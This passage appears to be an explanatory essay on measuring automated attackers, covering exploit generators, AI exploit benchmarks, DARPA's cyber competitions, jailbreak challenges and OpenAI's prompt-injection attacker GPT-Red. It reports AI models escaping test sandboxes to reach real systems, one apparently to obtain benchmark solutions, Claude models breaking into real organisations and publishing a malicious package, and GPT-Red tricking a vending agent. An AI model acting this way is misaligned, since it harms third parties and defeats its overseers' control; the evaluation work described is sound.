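2. Work out whether an attacker could use it to do something forbidden.
3. Build an input that does this.
4. Run the program on the input and check what happens.

The final check reliably confirms when an exploit works. When the tool produces no exploit, the flaw could be harmless or the tool could be too weak.

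The Carnegie Mellon group got a rough idea of how often their tool was too weak. In June 2012 they fuzzed 1,168 programs from Debian, another version of Linux, for about 13 minutes. They traced the resulting 756 crashes to 52 bugs, and found by hand that an attacker could take control of a program through five of them. Mayhem, their exploit generator, produced working exploits for four of the five, each in under 30 seconds. It missed the other because of one unnecessary condition in its calculations. About 10% of the 52 bugs were exploitable, compared with about 2% of the 48 for which Mayhem found no exploit. Mayhem's failure to exploit a bug was therefore useful evidence that the bug was not exploitable, but five exploitable bugs are far too few to estimate the tool's sensitivity reliably.

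### The first exploit generators

Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, gave their system the flawed and repaired versions of five Microsoft programs. The difference between the two versions showed roughly where the flaw was and which inputs the repair blocked. The system produced an exploit for each program, usually within a few minutes. Windows Update needed about a day to reach 80% of computers, so anyone who received a repair early could use such a system to attack the computers still waiting for it.

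However, Brumley and colleagues counted any input that broke a safety rule as an exploit, even if it might only crash the program. The security company Errata Security objected in a blog post, *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), that a working exploit takes many steps and that the system automated only one of them, and only in certain cases.

Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011) answered much of this objection in *AEG*. Their system found the flaws itself, wrote exploits that gave the attacker a command line on the machine, and ran them to confirm that they worked. It produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, in just under two minutes each on average. Two of the exploits used previously unreported flaws. In *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues (2012) did the same without the programs' source code. Mayhem demonstrated exploitable flaws in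 29 Linux and Windows programs, and two of these flaws were also new.

| System | Programs | Exploits | Help it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brumley and colleagues, 2008 | 5 | 5 | The repaired version of every program |
| AEG, 2011 | 14 | 16 | Source code, plus part of the input for 6 exploits |
| Mayhem, 2012 | 29 | 29 | For 10 programs, an input that already caused a crash; for 5 others, the start of an input |

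These perfect records are weak evidence of sensitivity, because the researchers chose programs they already knew to be vulnerable. AEG and Mayhem also did not try to bypass the standard defences of modern operating systems. Mayhem could also depend heavily on its hints. Cha and colleagues gradually shortened the crashing inputs for six programs, and for most of them, removing one more character eventually made Mayhem fail to find the flaw within the time limit. *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) lists Mayhem among the winning systems of the later Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking competition for machines.

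### Too many paths

The main obstacle was the number of paths through a program. Each yes-or-no decision can double it, so ten decisions in a row can produce 1,024 paths, and 40 can produce about a trillion. A tool that checked 1,000 paths a second would need about a second for ten decisions and about 35 years for 40. Loops make this worse, because each extra pass through a loop creates a new path.

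AEG and Mayhem explored programs path by path, so in the worst case doubling their computing power let them follow only one more branching decision. The computing power that fuzzing needs rises similarly steeply. The hints helped because they ruled out most paths in advance. KLEE, the existing tool on which Avgerinos and colleagues built AEG, found only one of the flaws that AEG exploited.

In early 2013, exploit generators could typically handle programs the size of common Linux utilities, but not flaws deep inside a web browser. According to Heelan's *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, nobody was working on browsers or on kernels, the core programs of operating systems. Nobody was building exploit generators that could deal with randomised memory locations, one of the most common defences, either.

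Human experts read the code and guess where the programmer went wrong instead of checking every path. AEG used a crude version of this method. When it found a harmless bug, it searched further along the same path first, because one mistake suggests that the programmer was confused and may have made another nearby. Language models can make much better guesses about where the bugs are.

### AI agents on public benchmarks

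*CyberGym* (2025) tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a known flaw. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the program's code from before it was fixed, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The benchmark contains 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. The best agents in the 2025 paper reproduced about 20% of them, and the researchers also found 34 new flaws with the agents' help.

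Progress was so fast that by April 2026 Anthropic's newest model had mostly saturated the benchmarks the company relied on, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have since built harder benchmarks. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find a flaw, prove it and repair it, using 920 flaws from 139 projects.

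*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, the step that Errata Security had found missing in 2008. The benchmark has 898 tasks: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 from the Linux kernel. The agent receives the code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to retrieve a secret that it can reach only by running code without permission.

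Retrieving the secret is easy to check automatically, but it doesn't show which flaw the agent used. An AI judge, also an agent, therefore reads the record of each successful run and accepts the run only if the attacking agent exploited the intended flaw. When tested on 58 runs labelled by human experts, one judge agreed with the experts on all 58 and another on 56.

The researchers ran the main test with standard defences off, then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on:

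| Model | Secrets retrieved | Successes through the intended flaw | Successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

As the last column shows, the standard defences stopped every exploit from the four weakest models, but Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 tasks. A tester who had used only those four models might have concluded that the defences were enough against AI attackers. All of these models date from the spring of 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

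A model can score low for reasons other than a lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but scored lower, partly because it often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. The researchers used special access to run the main test with the companies' safety filters off. With OpenAI's filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

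Even the best agent, Mythos Preview, missed many exploitable flaws. Its 157 successes in two hours were at most 66% of what was possible, since the agents together solved 239 tasks, counting some longer runs. The true share could be much lower, because nobody knows how many of the other 659 flaws are exploitable. Only Mythos Preview solved 56 of the tasks, and only GPT-5.5 solved another 26. The five weaker models added four tasks that both of these had missed. Each agent had only one attempt per task, so luck probably explains some of these differences. Still, a tester who can run several attackers has a reason to use more than the best one.

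### What Claude Mythos found in old code

When a benchmark uses known flaws, a model may remember the answers from its training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore had Mythos Preview search for flaws that nobody had reported. Anthropic did not release this model to the public, but gave it to selected companies and software developers so that they could repair their own systems first.

One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an outsider crash a machine over the network. Another, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a video program that many services use and that researchers have fuzzed heavily. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

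By the rule of three, five million independent runs without a failure would put the failure rate below about one in 1.7 million, but only for inputs like those the tools generated. The flaw appears only under a condition that ordinary videos, even randomly altered ones, almost never meet. A model that works out the condition by reading the code can build an input that meets it.

This code's clean record therefore depended on the tools that tested it as well as on the code itself. The tools apparently had almost no chance of detecting this particular flaw, however many other bugs they had found. If Mythos Preview stops finding flaws in the same code, that result will also depend on how well it can detect them.

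The FFmpeg flaw is also less serious than its age suggests. Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would struggle to turn it into a working exploit. They report thousands of other flaws that the model rated high or critical severity. Contractors checked 198 of these reports and gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of cases. But in September 2026, the security researcher Patrick Garrity reported that Mythos had rated about 90% of its findings as high-severity, while the software's maintainers put the share closer to 60%.

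### Was it skill, or money and attention?

Anthropic may have found these flaws because it spent more on computing. The OpenBSD search took about 1,000 runs and cost nearly $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Probably few people had spent $20,000 on such a search before, so computing could explain much of the OpenBSD result. It explains less of the FFmpeg result, because FFmpeg had already been fuzzed for years.

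One comparison between models helps to separate skill from computing power. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software, and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes at grades 1 and 2, and one at grade 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 at grades 1 and 2, a handful at grades 3 and 4, and ten at grade 5, which means complete control of the program. Both models had the same number of runs, although each run of a larger model probably takes more computing power.

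In the other comparison, Wang, Schiller and colleagues gave the same two models six hours per task instead of two. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first half hour and then made almost no progress. Mythos Preview was still adding successes after two hours. Longer runs didn't make up for the weaker model's lack of skill. Many separate attempts might have helped it more, but the experiment didn't test that.

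Greater attention is harder to rule out as an explanation. Much old code goes unread for years, so a company that sends an AI agent to read every promising file may find flaws that a competent person would have found if anyone had paid for the time. In one independent test, all eight open models tested identified one of Mythos Preview's best-known flaws, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. How much this result matters depends on what the testers showed the models, because recognising a flaw in a short, preselected passage is much easier than finding it in an entire operating system. A better test would give a weaker model the same 1,000 runs on the whole of OpenBSD.

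Selection could also have made the model look stronger than it is. Anthropic chose which software to search and which of the model's thousands of findings to describe, and it had a commercial interest in impressive results. Selection is less of a concern in the comparison on 7,000 entry points, because both models were tested on the same large set of programs.

Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. But Anthropic has said that almost every successful run in its Firefox tests relied on the same two flaws. The 181 successes therefore show that Mythos Preview can exploit those flaws reliably, but not that it can exploit many different ones.

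Skill probably explains most of the difference between the two Claude models, since they faced the same programs and flaws. It is less clear how much of the gap between Mythos Preview and decades of earlier testing comes from skill, because money and attention changed at the same time. The distinction matters little in practice to someone relying on an old clean result, because a real attacker can also buy computing and examine neglected code.

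These targets were ordinary programs, which have no general capability. Success depended on whether the attacker was skilled enough for the particular flaw. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to find or exploit flaws, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. General capability therefore helped the attacker a great deal, even though the targets had none.

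### When test attackers reached real systems

A stronger attacker can also make the test dangerous. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the software developer Willison (2026), the break-in was an attempt to get the solutions to the benchmark OpenAI was running.

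Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment.

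The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 got into one company's systems in four runs, and in one or more of them reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that the internet might be real, then wrongly concluded that it was part of the simulation.
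- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they are only weak evidence that newer models behave better. The incidents didn't require exceptional skill. Claude had an open connection and used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, whereas OpenAI's models had used a new flaw to escape. An agent that keeps trying can do real damage with basic methods if the testers have left a way out.

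Part of the danger comes from testers removing an attacker's safeguards to make it more useful. Anthropic ran the models without the filters and monitoring it adds before release, because these would have hidden what the models could do. The company says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. Removing safeguards gives testers a better measurement, but they have to rely on the test environment to contain the attacker.

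Anthropic and Irregular didn't check that environment well enough and missed the open connection for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either. The absence of reported incidents before July was, again, only weak evidence that none had occurred.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It said it would expand its continuous monitoring of test runs, improve its tools for investigating them and check its outside suppliers more rigorously. It also began discussing an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, the company also temporarily halted AI training and made organisational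 changes. Anthropic now argues that a test environment needs to be as secure as any other system its models run in, even when everything inside it is fictional.

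## What the Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge showed

Nobody knows how many of the flaws that the AI agents in ExploitGym failed to exploit were exploitable at all. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has held two competitions for cyber reasoning systems. The competitions largely avoided this problem because the organisers planted the flaws and could count how many the systems missed.

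### The 2016 final

The first competition, the Cyber Grand Challenge, began with over 100 teams, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page. Seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. DARPA gave each of them 64 servers, and once the final began, the developers could not intervene.

The targets were 82 small programs the organisers had prepared for the contest. Each contained at least one planted flaw, and the program's author had to supply an attack proving that the flaw was exploitable. The machines received compiled programs without the source code. To make the machines' job easier, DARPA ran everything on a simplified operating system with only seven system calls, the requests a program can make to the operating system. Linux has more than 300, and many analysis tools need a model of what each one does.

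The final lasted 96 rounds, or just over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive. In each round, a machine could attack its opponents' copies of the programs and replace its own copies with repaired versions. An attack succeeded only if the machine crashed a program in a precisely controlled way, as an attacker would when taking it over, or read secret data from its memory.

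*Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) describes how one of the seven machines worked. The machine looked for crashes with a fuzzer. When the fuzzer got stuck, the machine used symbolic execution, a slower technique that solves equations to find inputs that reach new code. Another component then tried a fixed list of methods for turning each crash into a working attack. Other components wrote repairs, tested them and decided what to submit. A team of a dozen people built most of the machine in about three months.

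### Why a repair could cost more than it saved

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they and the other organisers designed the scoring. For each program in each round, a machine received

100 × availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 1, and fell if the machine's copy of the program lost functions, became more than 5% slower or used over 5% more memory. Security was 2 if no opponent attacked that copy successfully, and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six opponents that the machine itself attacked successfully. A machine that did nothing therefore got 200 points for a program if no opponent attacked it successfully, and 100 if any did. The maximum score for a program was 400.

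Replacing a program took it offline for one round, so its availability score was zero and the machine earned no points for it. The organisers wanted to imitate the harm caused by downtime and to give opponents a chance to inspect the new version.

Suppose a program stays in the contest for 20 rounds and a machine has a perfect repair ready. Leaving aside points for attacking others, its total depends on when it uses the repair:

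| Strategy | Nobody ever attacks successfully | An opponent can attack from round 11 on |
|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Repair in the first round | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| Repair after the first successful attack | 4,000 | 3,700 |

Repairing a program before an attack, rather than waiting for one, gains 100 points if a successful attack follows and loses 200 if none does, so it raises the expected score only when the chance of a successful attack is above two thirds. In the final, competitors successfully attacked only 20 of the 82 programs. Price and colleagues concluded that waiting for an attack would have produced higher scores, and that several teams had lost points by repairing programs that nobody exploited.

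An imperfect repair could do much more harm. Some programs were so small that a modest increase in memory use could bring availability close to zero. At least two teams badly slowed their own services with faulty replacements.

### How the winner survived a breakdown

The programmer fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, extracted the final scores from DARPA's data and estimated what a machine that did nothing would have received:

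| Machine | Final score |
|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| A machine that did nothing (estimate) | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 |
| Galactica | 247,534 |
| Jima | 246,437 |
| Crspy | 236,248 |

A perfect score would have been 568,800. Five of the seven machines scored lower than they apparently would have if they had been switched off. Attacks succeeded in only 259 of 1,422 cases, counting each program once per round.

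The estimate could be somewhat too high. fuzyll points out that an attack may have failed against every competitor only because they had all repaired the program, and would have worked against a machine that had repaired nothing. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues assumed, more harshly, that once an attack appeared it would continue in every later round. They estimated that a machine that did nothing would have scored 255,678, which would still have taken third place.

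Mayhem, a descendant of the 2012 research system, won $2 million even though it broke down partway through. It was taking too long to receive data, and according to fuzyll it did nothing for about the last 30 rounds. The round-by-round scores suggest the trouble may have started earlier. Mayhem built a lead of about 12,000 points over the imaginary idle machine in the first 38 rounds, then didn't outscore it in any of the other 58. Its opponents kept working but, for the most part, gained little from it.

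Mechanical Phish exploited 15 programs in the Cyber Grand Challenge, compared with 11 for the next best machine, but finished third. Its developers had programmed it to submit repairs as soon as they were ready. In a simulation they ran afterwards, it would have won with a score of 271,506 if it had repaired only the programs it could exploit. The final ranking is therefore a poor guide to which machine was the strongest attacker.

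### What all seven machines missed

Seven of the best automated attackers of 2016 together succeeded against only 20 of 82 programs, all of which had flaws, for a sensitivity of roughly 24%. In a safety test, the other 62 programs would have passed. If a program had a 50% chance of having a flaw, a clean result from all seven machines would lower that chance only to about 43%. Mechanical Phish alone succeeded against 15 programs, a sensitivity of about 18%. The other six machines, with far more computing power between them, added only five.

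These figures probably understate what the machines could find. Programs stayed in the contest for an average of about 17 rounds, or 100 minutes. An attack counted only if it worked against an opponent's copy of the program, which the opponent might already have repaired. The machines also had to exploit flaws, which is harder than finding them. In the qualifying round, where a crash was enough, an early version of Mechanical Phish crashed 42 of about 130 programs.

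*DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017) quotes a mailing-list summary by Chris Eagle, one of the organisers. Most of the flaws that the machines proved were stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a temporary storage space. Flaws in the heap, the memory that a program allocates as it runs, were much harder to exploit. In Eagle's opinion, only one successful attack exploited genuine heap corruption. The programs managed their heaps with custom code that the machines had never seen.

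Shoshitaishvili and colleagues give another reason for the misses. A human attacker often prepares a program's memory before triggering the flaw. Mechanical Phish couldn't go back and do this, so it depended on the fuzzer happening to produce a crash with memory already in the right state.

Simple flaws could also be hard for machines to exploit. The notes in Lunge Technology's *CROMU 00093* describe one target's flaws as basic, outdated and probably easy to find. But the target was made up of four programs that passed messages to one another, which the organisers thought might confuse some machines. In round 47, team CSDS's machine attacked at least five opponents through this target and failed each time.

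Machines did not always need skill to succeed. When one machine had no working attack for a program, it guessed the secret data, and it was right once. It also replaced working attacks with guesses at least twice. Another team added a decoy flaw to its programs. The flaw looked exploitable when opponents analysed the programs but could not be reached on the contest's hardware, and several machines wasted attacks on it. They had studied a target that behaved differently from the one they were attacking. The same can happen to testers of an AI model that recognises a test.

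Eagle also reported that at least five of the 20 programs in which the machines proved a flaw involved flaws the organisers hadn't planted. The machines may therefore have proved a planted flaw in only 15 programs or fewer. The organisers didn't know about every flaw in the programs, even though they had written or commissioned all of them.

### Mayhem against human teams

DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge alongside DEF CON, a hacking conference with its own competition for the best human teams. The organisers of that competition invited Mayhem to play. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, said that any finish except last place would be shocking (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, according to Communications of the ACM.

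Some of the conditions favoured Mayhem. LegitBS, the group that ran the human competition, had copied the format of DARPA's contest, so Mayhem was playing the kind of game it was built for. The rules also penalised patching, as DARPA's had (LegitBS, 2016).

Other conditions favoured the humans. Their game ran for about 48 hours instead of nine, which gave them time to study the programs and change their plans. Mayhem had broken down the day before, so its developers had less than a day to deal with the fault. The human teams could also use their own machines. Shellphish, which had qualified for both competitions, brought the one it had built, Mechanical Phish.

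Mechanical Phish recorded how its human teammates interacted with a program and used those interactions as starting points for its fuzzer. Many times, this led it to flaws deep in a program that it could not have found otherwise. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that Mechanical Phish, working from human inputs, found more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team discovered. They didn't run a controlled comparison, but it is plausible that the human inputs helped it find these flaws, because good starting inputs can save a fuzzer an enormous number of tries.

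Mayhem's result shows that one autonomous machine in 2016 was weaker than strong human teams with tools. It doesn't show how people would have done without tools, or how far behind Mayhem would have been after a week of repairs.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. The most detailed account is *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which competitors and organisers wrote together. Many of the writers belonged to the winning team, Team Atlanta.

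The targets in the AI Cyber Challenge final were real open-source projects in C and Java, ranging from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, contrasts this with the "contrived computer architecture" of the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. The organisers planted 63 flaws, mostly handmade and modelled on old ones, so that language models couldn't recall the answers from their training data. Seven finalists ran their systems for about 143 hours, each with up to $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language model credit. A repair earned up to six points and a proof of a flaw up to two, so teams no longer had to weigh the benefit of a repair against the downtime it might cause.

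DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% and repaired 25%. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, which would have made the discovery rate 77%, and later corrected the total to 63.

The rise from 24% in 2016 to 86% in 2025 does not measure progress, because the two contests set different tasks. The 2025 systems had the source code, much more time, and often a list of recent changes that showed roughly where to look. They also only had to cause a crash or similar failure, while the 2016 machines needed a working exploit. But the 2025 software was far larger and more realistic.

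The 86% is also the teams' combined result. The system from Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, found 28 vulnerabilities, at least one of which the organisers hadn't planted. It therefore found at most 43% of the planted ones.

### What language models added

To separate the contribution of language models from that of ordinary fuzzing, Zhang and colleagues ran a plain fuzzer on the same flaws after the contest. They gave it three runs of up to six hours per test program, for a total of 8,906 processor-hours:

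| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by plain fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by the contest systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Fuzzing alone found more than half of the flaws, but only four of the 23 in Java. Java programs often expect highly structured inputs, such as spreadsheets, which fuzzing's random changes rarely produce. A language model can work out the required structure from the code.

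The models helped most in tasks that gave the system a hint by showing it a recent change to the code. Of the 22 flaws that only the contest systems found, 15 were in these tasks. Two teams also used directed fuzzing, an older method of steering a fuzzer towards chosen code, but in these tasks they found nothing that the other teams had missed.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the advantage over fuzzing to language models, because the teams had few other improvements in common. Three of the systems were mainly basic fuzzing plus language models, and all three found flaws that the fuzzer had missed. This is good evidence that the models helped, but it doesn't show how much, because nobody reran the contest systems without the models, and a longer fuzzing run or better seeds might have found some of the 22 flaws.

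The systems didn't necessarily need the most capable models. Trail of Bits avoided expensive reasoning models and broke the work into small, well-defined tasks for mid-range models. Spending on language models closely tracked the final ranking, with Team Atlanta spending $29,400 and last-placed Lacrosse about $600. But a system that crashed early also stopped incurring costs, so the pattern doesn't show that spending more would have earned more points.

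Of the seven flaws that neither approach found, two required the attacker to work backwards through several steps of encryption or similar transformations, and the language models made errors along the way. The other five were in a PDF library, where flaws made the program hang or run out of memory. The fuzzer kept triggering the same easy hang and couldn't reach the flaws behind it. The language models dated from early to mid 2025, so current ones may well find flaws like the first two. The misses in the PDF library were as much a problem with the testing setup as with the attacker.

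### Misses that had nothing to do with skill

The table implies that the seven teams together missed two of the 34 planted flaws that plain fuzzing could find, and that individual teams missed many more, even though all seven used fuzzing. Their systems found 54 planted flaws in total. Plain fuzzing could not have found 22 of those, which leaves 32 that it could.

Zhang and colleagues found that the causes were mostly mundane. One project, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably helped cause the second- and third-place systems to fail partway through. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and produced little except more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Even the winner failed silently on every task from one Java project. They estimate that a system that reliably applied plain fuzzing and a simple repair agent could have finished in the top three.

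Some systems had attackers strong enough to find a flaw, but failed to judge the finding correctly. One planted flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that checked each input once rejected valid proofs. Five others were near-copies in the same function, and several systems treated them as duplicates of one flaw. Another could be detected only with a particular sanitizer. Several teams had included that sanitizer, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly.

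Judging repairs was harder still. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI repair agents the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. Automatic checks accepted 110 of the resulting repairs, but human reviewers rejected 46 of those (42%). Some repairs only hid the symptom, for instance by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of steps. One prevented a crash but made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges. The more accurate contest systems still got 16% to 21% of their repairs wrong. Although crash detectors are almost always reliable for confirming flaws, the absence of a crash is weak evidence that a repair is correct.

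As in 2016, the ranking is a poor measure of which team was best at finding flaws. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proofs but finished sixth, because a bug stopped it from submitting most of its repairs. Theori would have come second without a penalty for inaccurate submissions. A low score could be due to a weak attacker, a full disk or a bad strategy, and the contest's records are often not good enough to tell which.

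### The cost per task

DARPA estimated the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people for reporting bugs. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney's slides for the award ceremony, defines a task as any successful proof, repair, assessment of a bug report, or bundle linking these. The comparison therefore makes the machines look too cheap, because one flaw could account for several tasks.

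The seven teams spent $359,000 in total. At DARPA's figure of $152 per success, that would pay for about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, right or wrong, after removing duplicates. DARPA's figure probably includes many repeats. Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws gives about $6,600 per flaw. This overstates the cost of finding a flaw a little, because the money also paid for repairs and for seven teams to find many of the same flaws.

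### Planted flaws and real ones

The share of planted flaws that systems find depends on which flaws the organisers plant. In the 2025 final, 21 of the 63 planted flaws were in three projects where the organisers had made most flaws easy to find so that they could test repairs. With harder flaws in those projects, the same systems would have found well below 86% of the total.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across ten projects, of which the systems repaired 12. Every team found at least one. These discoveries are more useful to anyone who runs the software than those of planted flaws, but their discovery rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many real flaws the seven systems missed.

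## How AI companies' own attackers compare with human testers

DARPA could count the flaws its machines missed because it had planted them. An AI company doesn't know every attack that would work on its model, but it can give an AI attacker and human testers the same task and compare their results. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such comparisons in 2026, and the AI attacker won both by a wide margin. The significance of these results depends on how skilled the human testers were and what resources they had.

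### What a crowd of people managed in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic challenged outsiders to jailbreak a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Filters called Constitutional Classifiers checked the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these first-generation filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic's jailbreak challenge had eight levels. HackerOne, which helped run it, reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, or nearly 900 per participant, in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams won a total of $55,000. One passed every level with a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across many requests, and another passed every level with one that was borderline universal. The other two needed several different jailbreaks.

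As a group, the participants showed that people could beat the filters, but most of them found no complete way through. If Anthropic had hired ten participants at random, the chance of including at least one winner would have been about 11%, counting each winning team as one participant. A test with ten such people would probably have found no complete break, even though the filters had the same flaws.

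"Better than human testers" can mean better than a typical tester, which is a low standard, or better than the best attack from a large crowd.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, specialises in prompt injection. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI then trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. The models it attacked, called defenders, learned at the same time. With the email assistant as the example, one round of this training would go as follows:

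1. The training program picks a task, such as answering the day's emails, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plant text, such as the body of one email, and a goal, such as leaking the house price.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at what the defender did and revises the draft. Eventually it submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider couldn't reach. GPT-Red gets no reward for these.
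5. The defender meets the final attack partway through its task. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack works, and the defender gets one if it ignores the attack and finishes the task.
6. The program adjusts both models and starts another round.

The defender has to finish the task because otherwise it could resist every attack by doing nothing. Wallace and colleagues used about as much compute for this training as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models, which made it the largest safety training run any developer had published.

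In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as most of the Go attackers had. It received the same reward for a familiar attack as for a new one.

An attacker gains less from exploiting one defender's weakness when it faces several defenders with different strengths, because a trick that beats one may fail against the next. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, the attacks it found for one defender did not always work on the other eight. It had apparently learned to look for each model's particular weakness. They also trained an attacker against an opponent that was not allowed to improve. That attacker did well against the opponent it had trained on and worse against unfamiliar ones.

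### GPT-Red against people and against GPT-5.5

To compare GPT-Red with human testers, OpenAI recreated the scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest held in late 2025. GPT-Red had not trained on them. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement.

The results for untrained GPT-5.5 help explain this difference. It did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without trying it on the target, and much better when it could query the target and revise. GPT-Red did better still. So the 84% reflects a capable model, the chance to practise on the target, and special training, and the experiment doesn't show that the model's capability alone gave any advantage over people.

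The human figure is also hard to interpret. Wallace and colleagues removed the human-written attack from each scenario and had the AI write a replacement, so the 13% seems to describe individual human attacks rather than the best the whole crowd could do. They don't report a test in which people got the same number of tries and the same feedback as GPT-Red. I read the result as showing that OpenAI's automated process beats a collection of human attacks, which is useful to OpenAI, but I would not treat 84% to 13% as a measure of relative skill.

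The comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 is cleaner, because GPT-Red is a specially trained copy of GPT-5.5. Both tried to extract private data from a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini, in ten scenarios. Each attacker made three independent runs, in which it could choose which scenario to try next and apply lessons from one to another. They progressed at a similar pace on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

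The two models presumably have similar benchmark scores, so the capability-gap formula would predict similar results for both. A tester who used only GPT-5.5 might have seen its progress level off and concluded that there was little left to find. The evidence is limited, with only ten scenarios and one small target, but it fits what Tan and colleagues found when they trained a much smaller attacker.

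GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50 too, and to cancel another customer's order.

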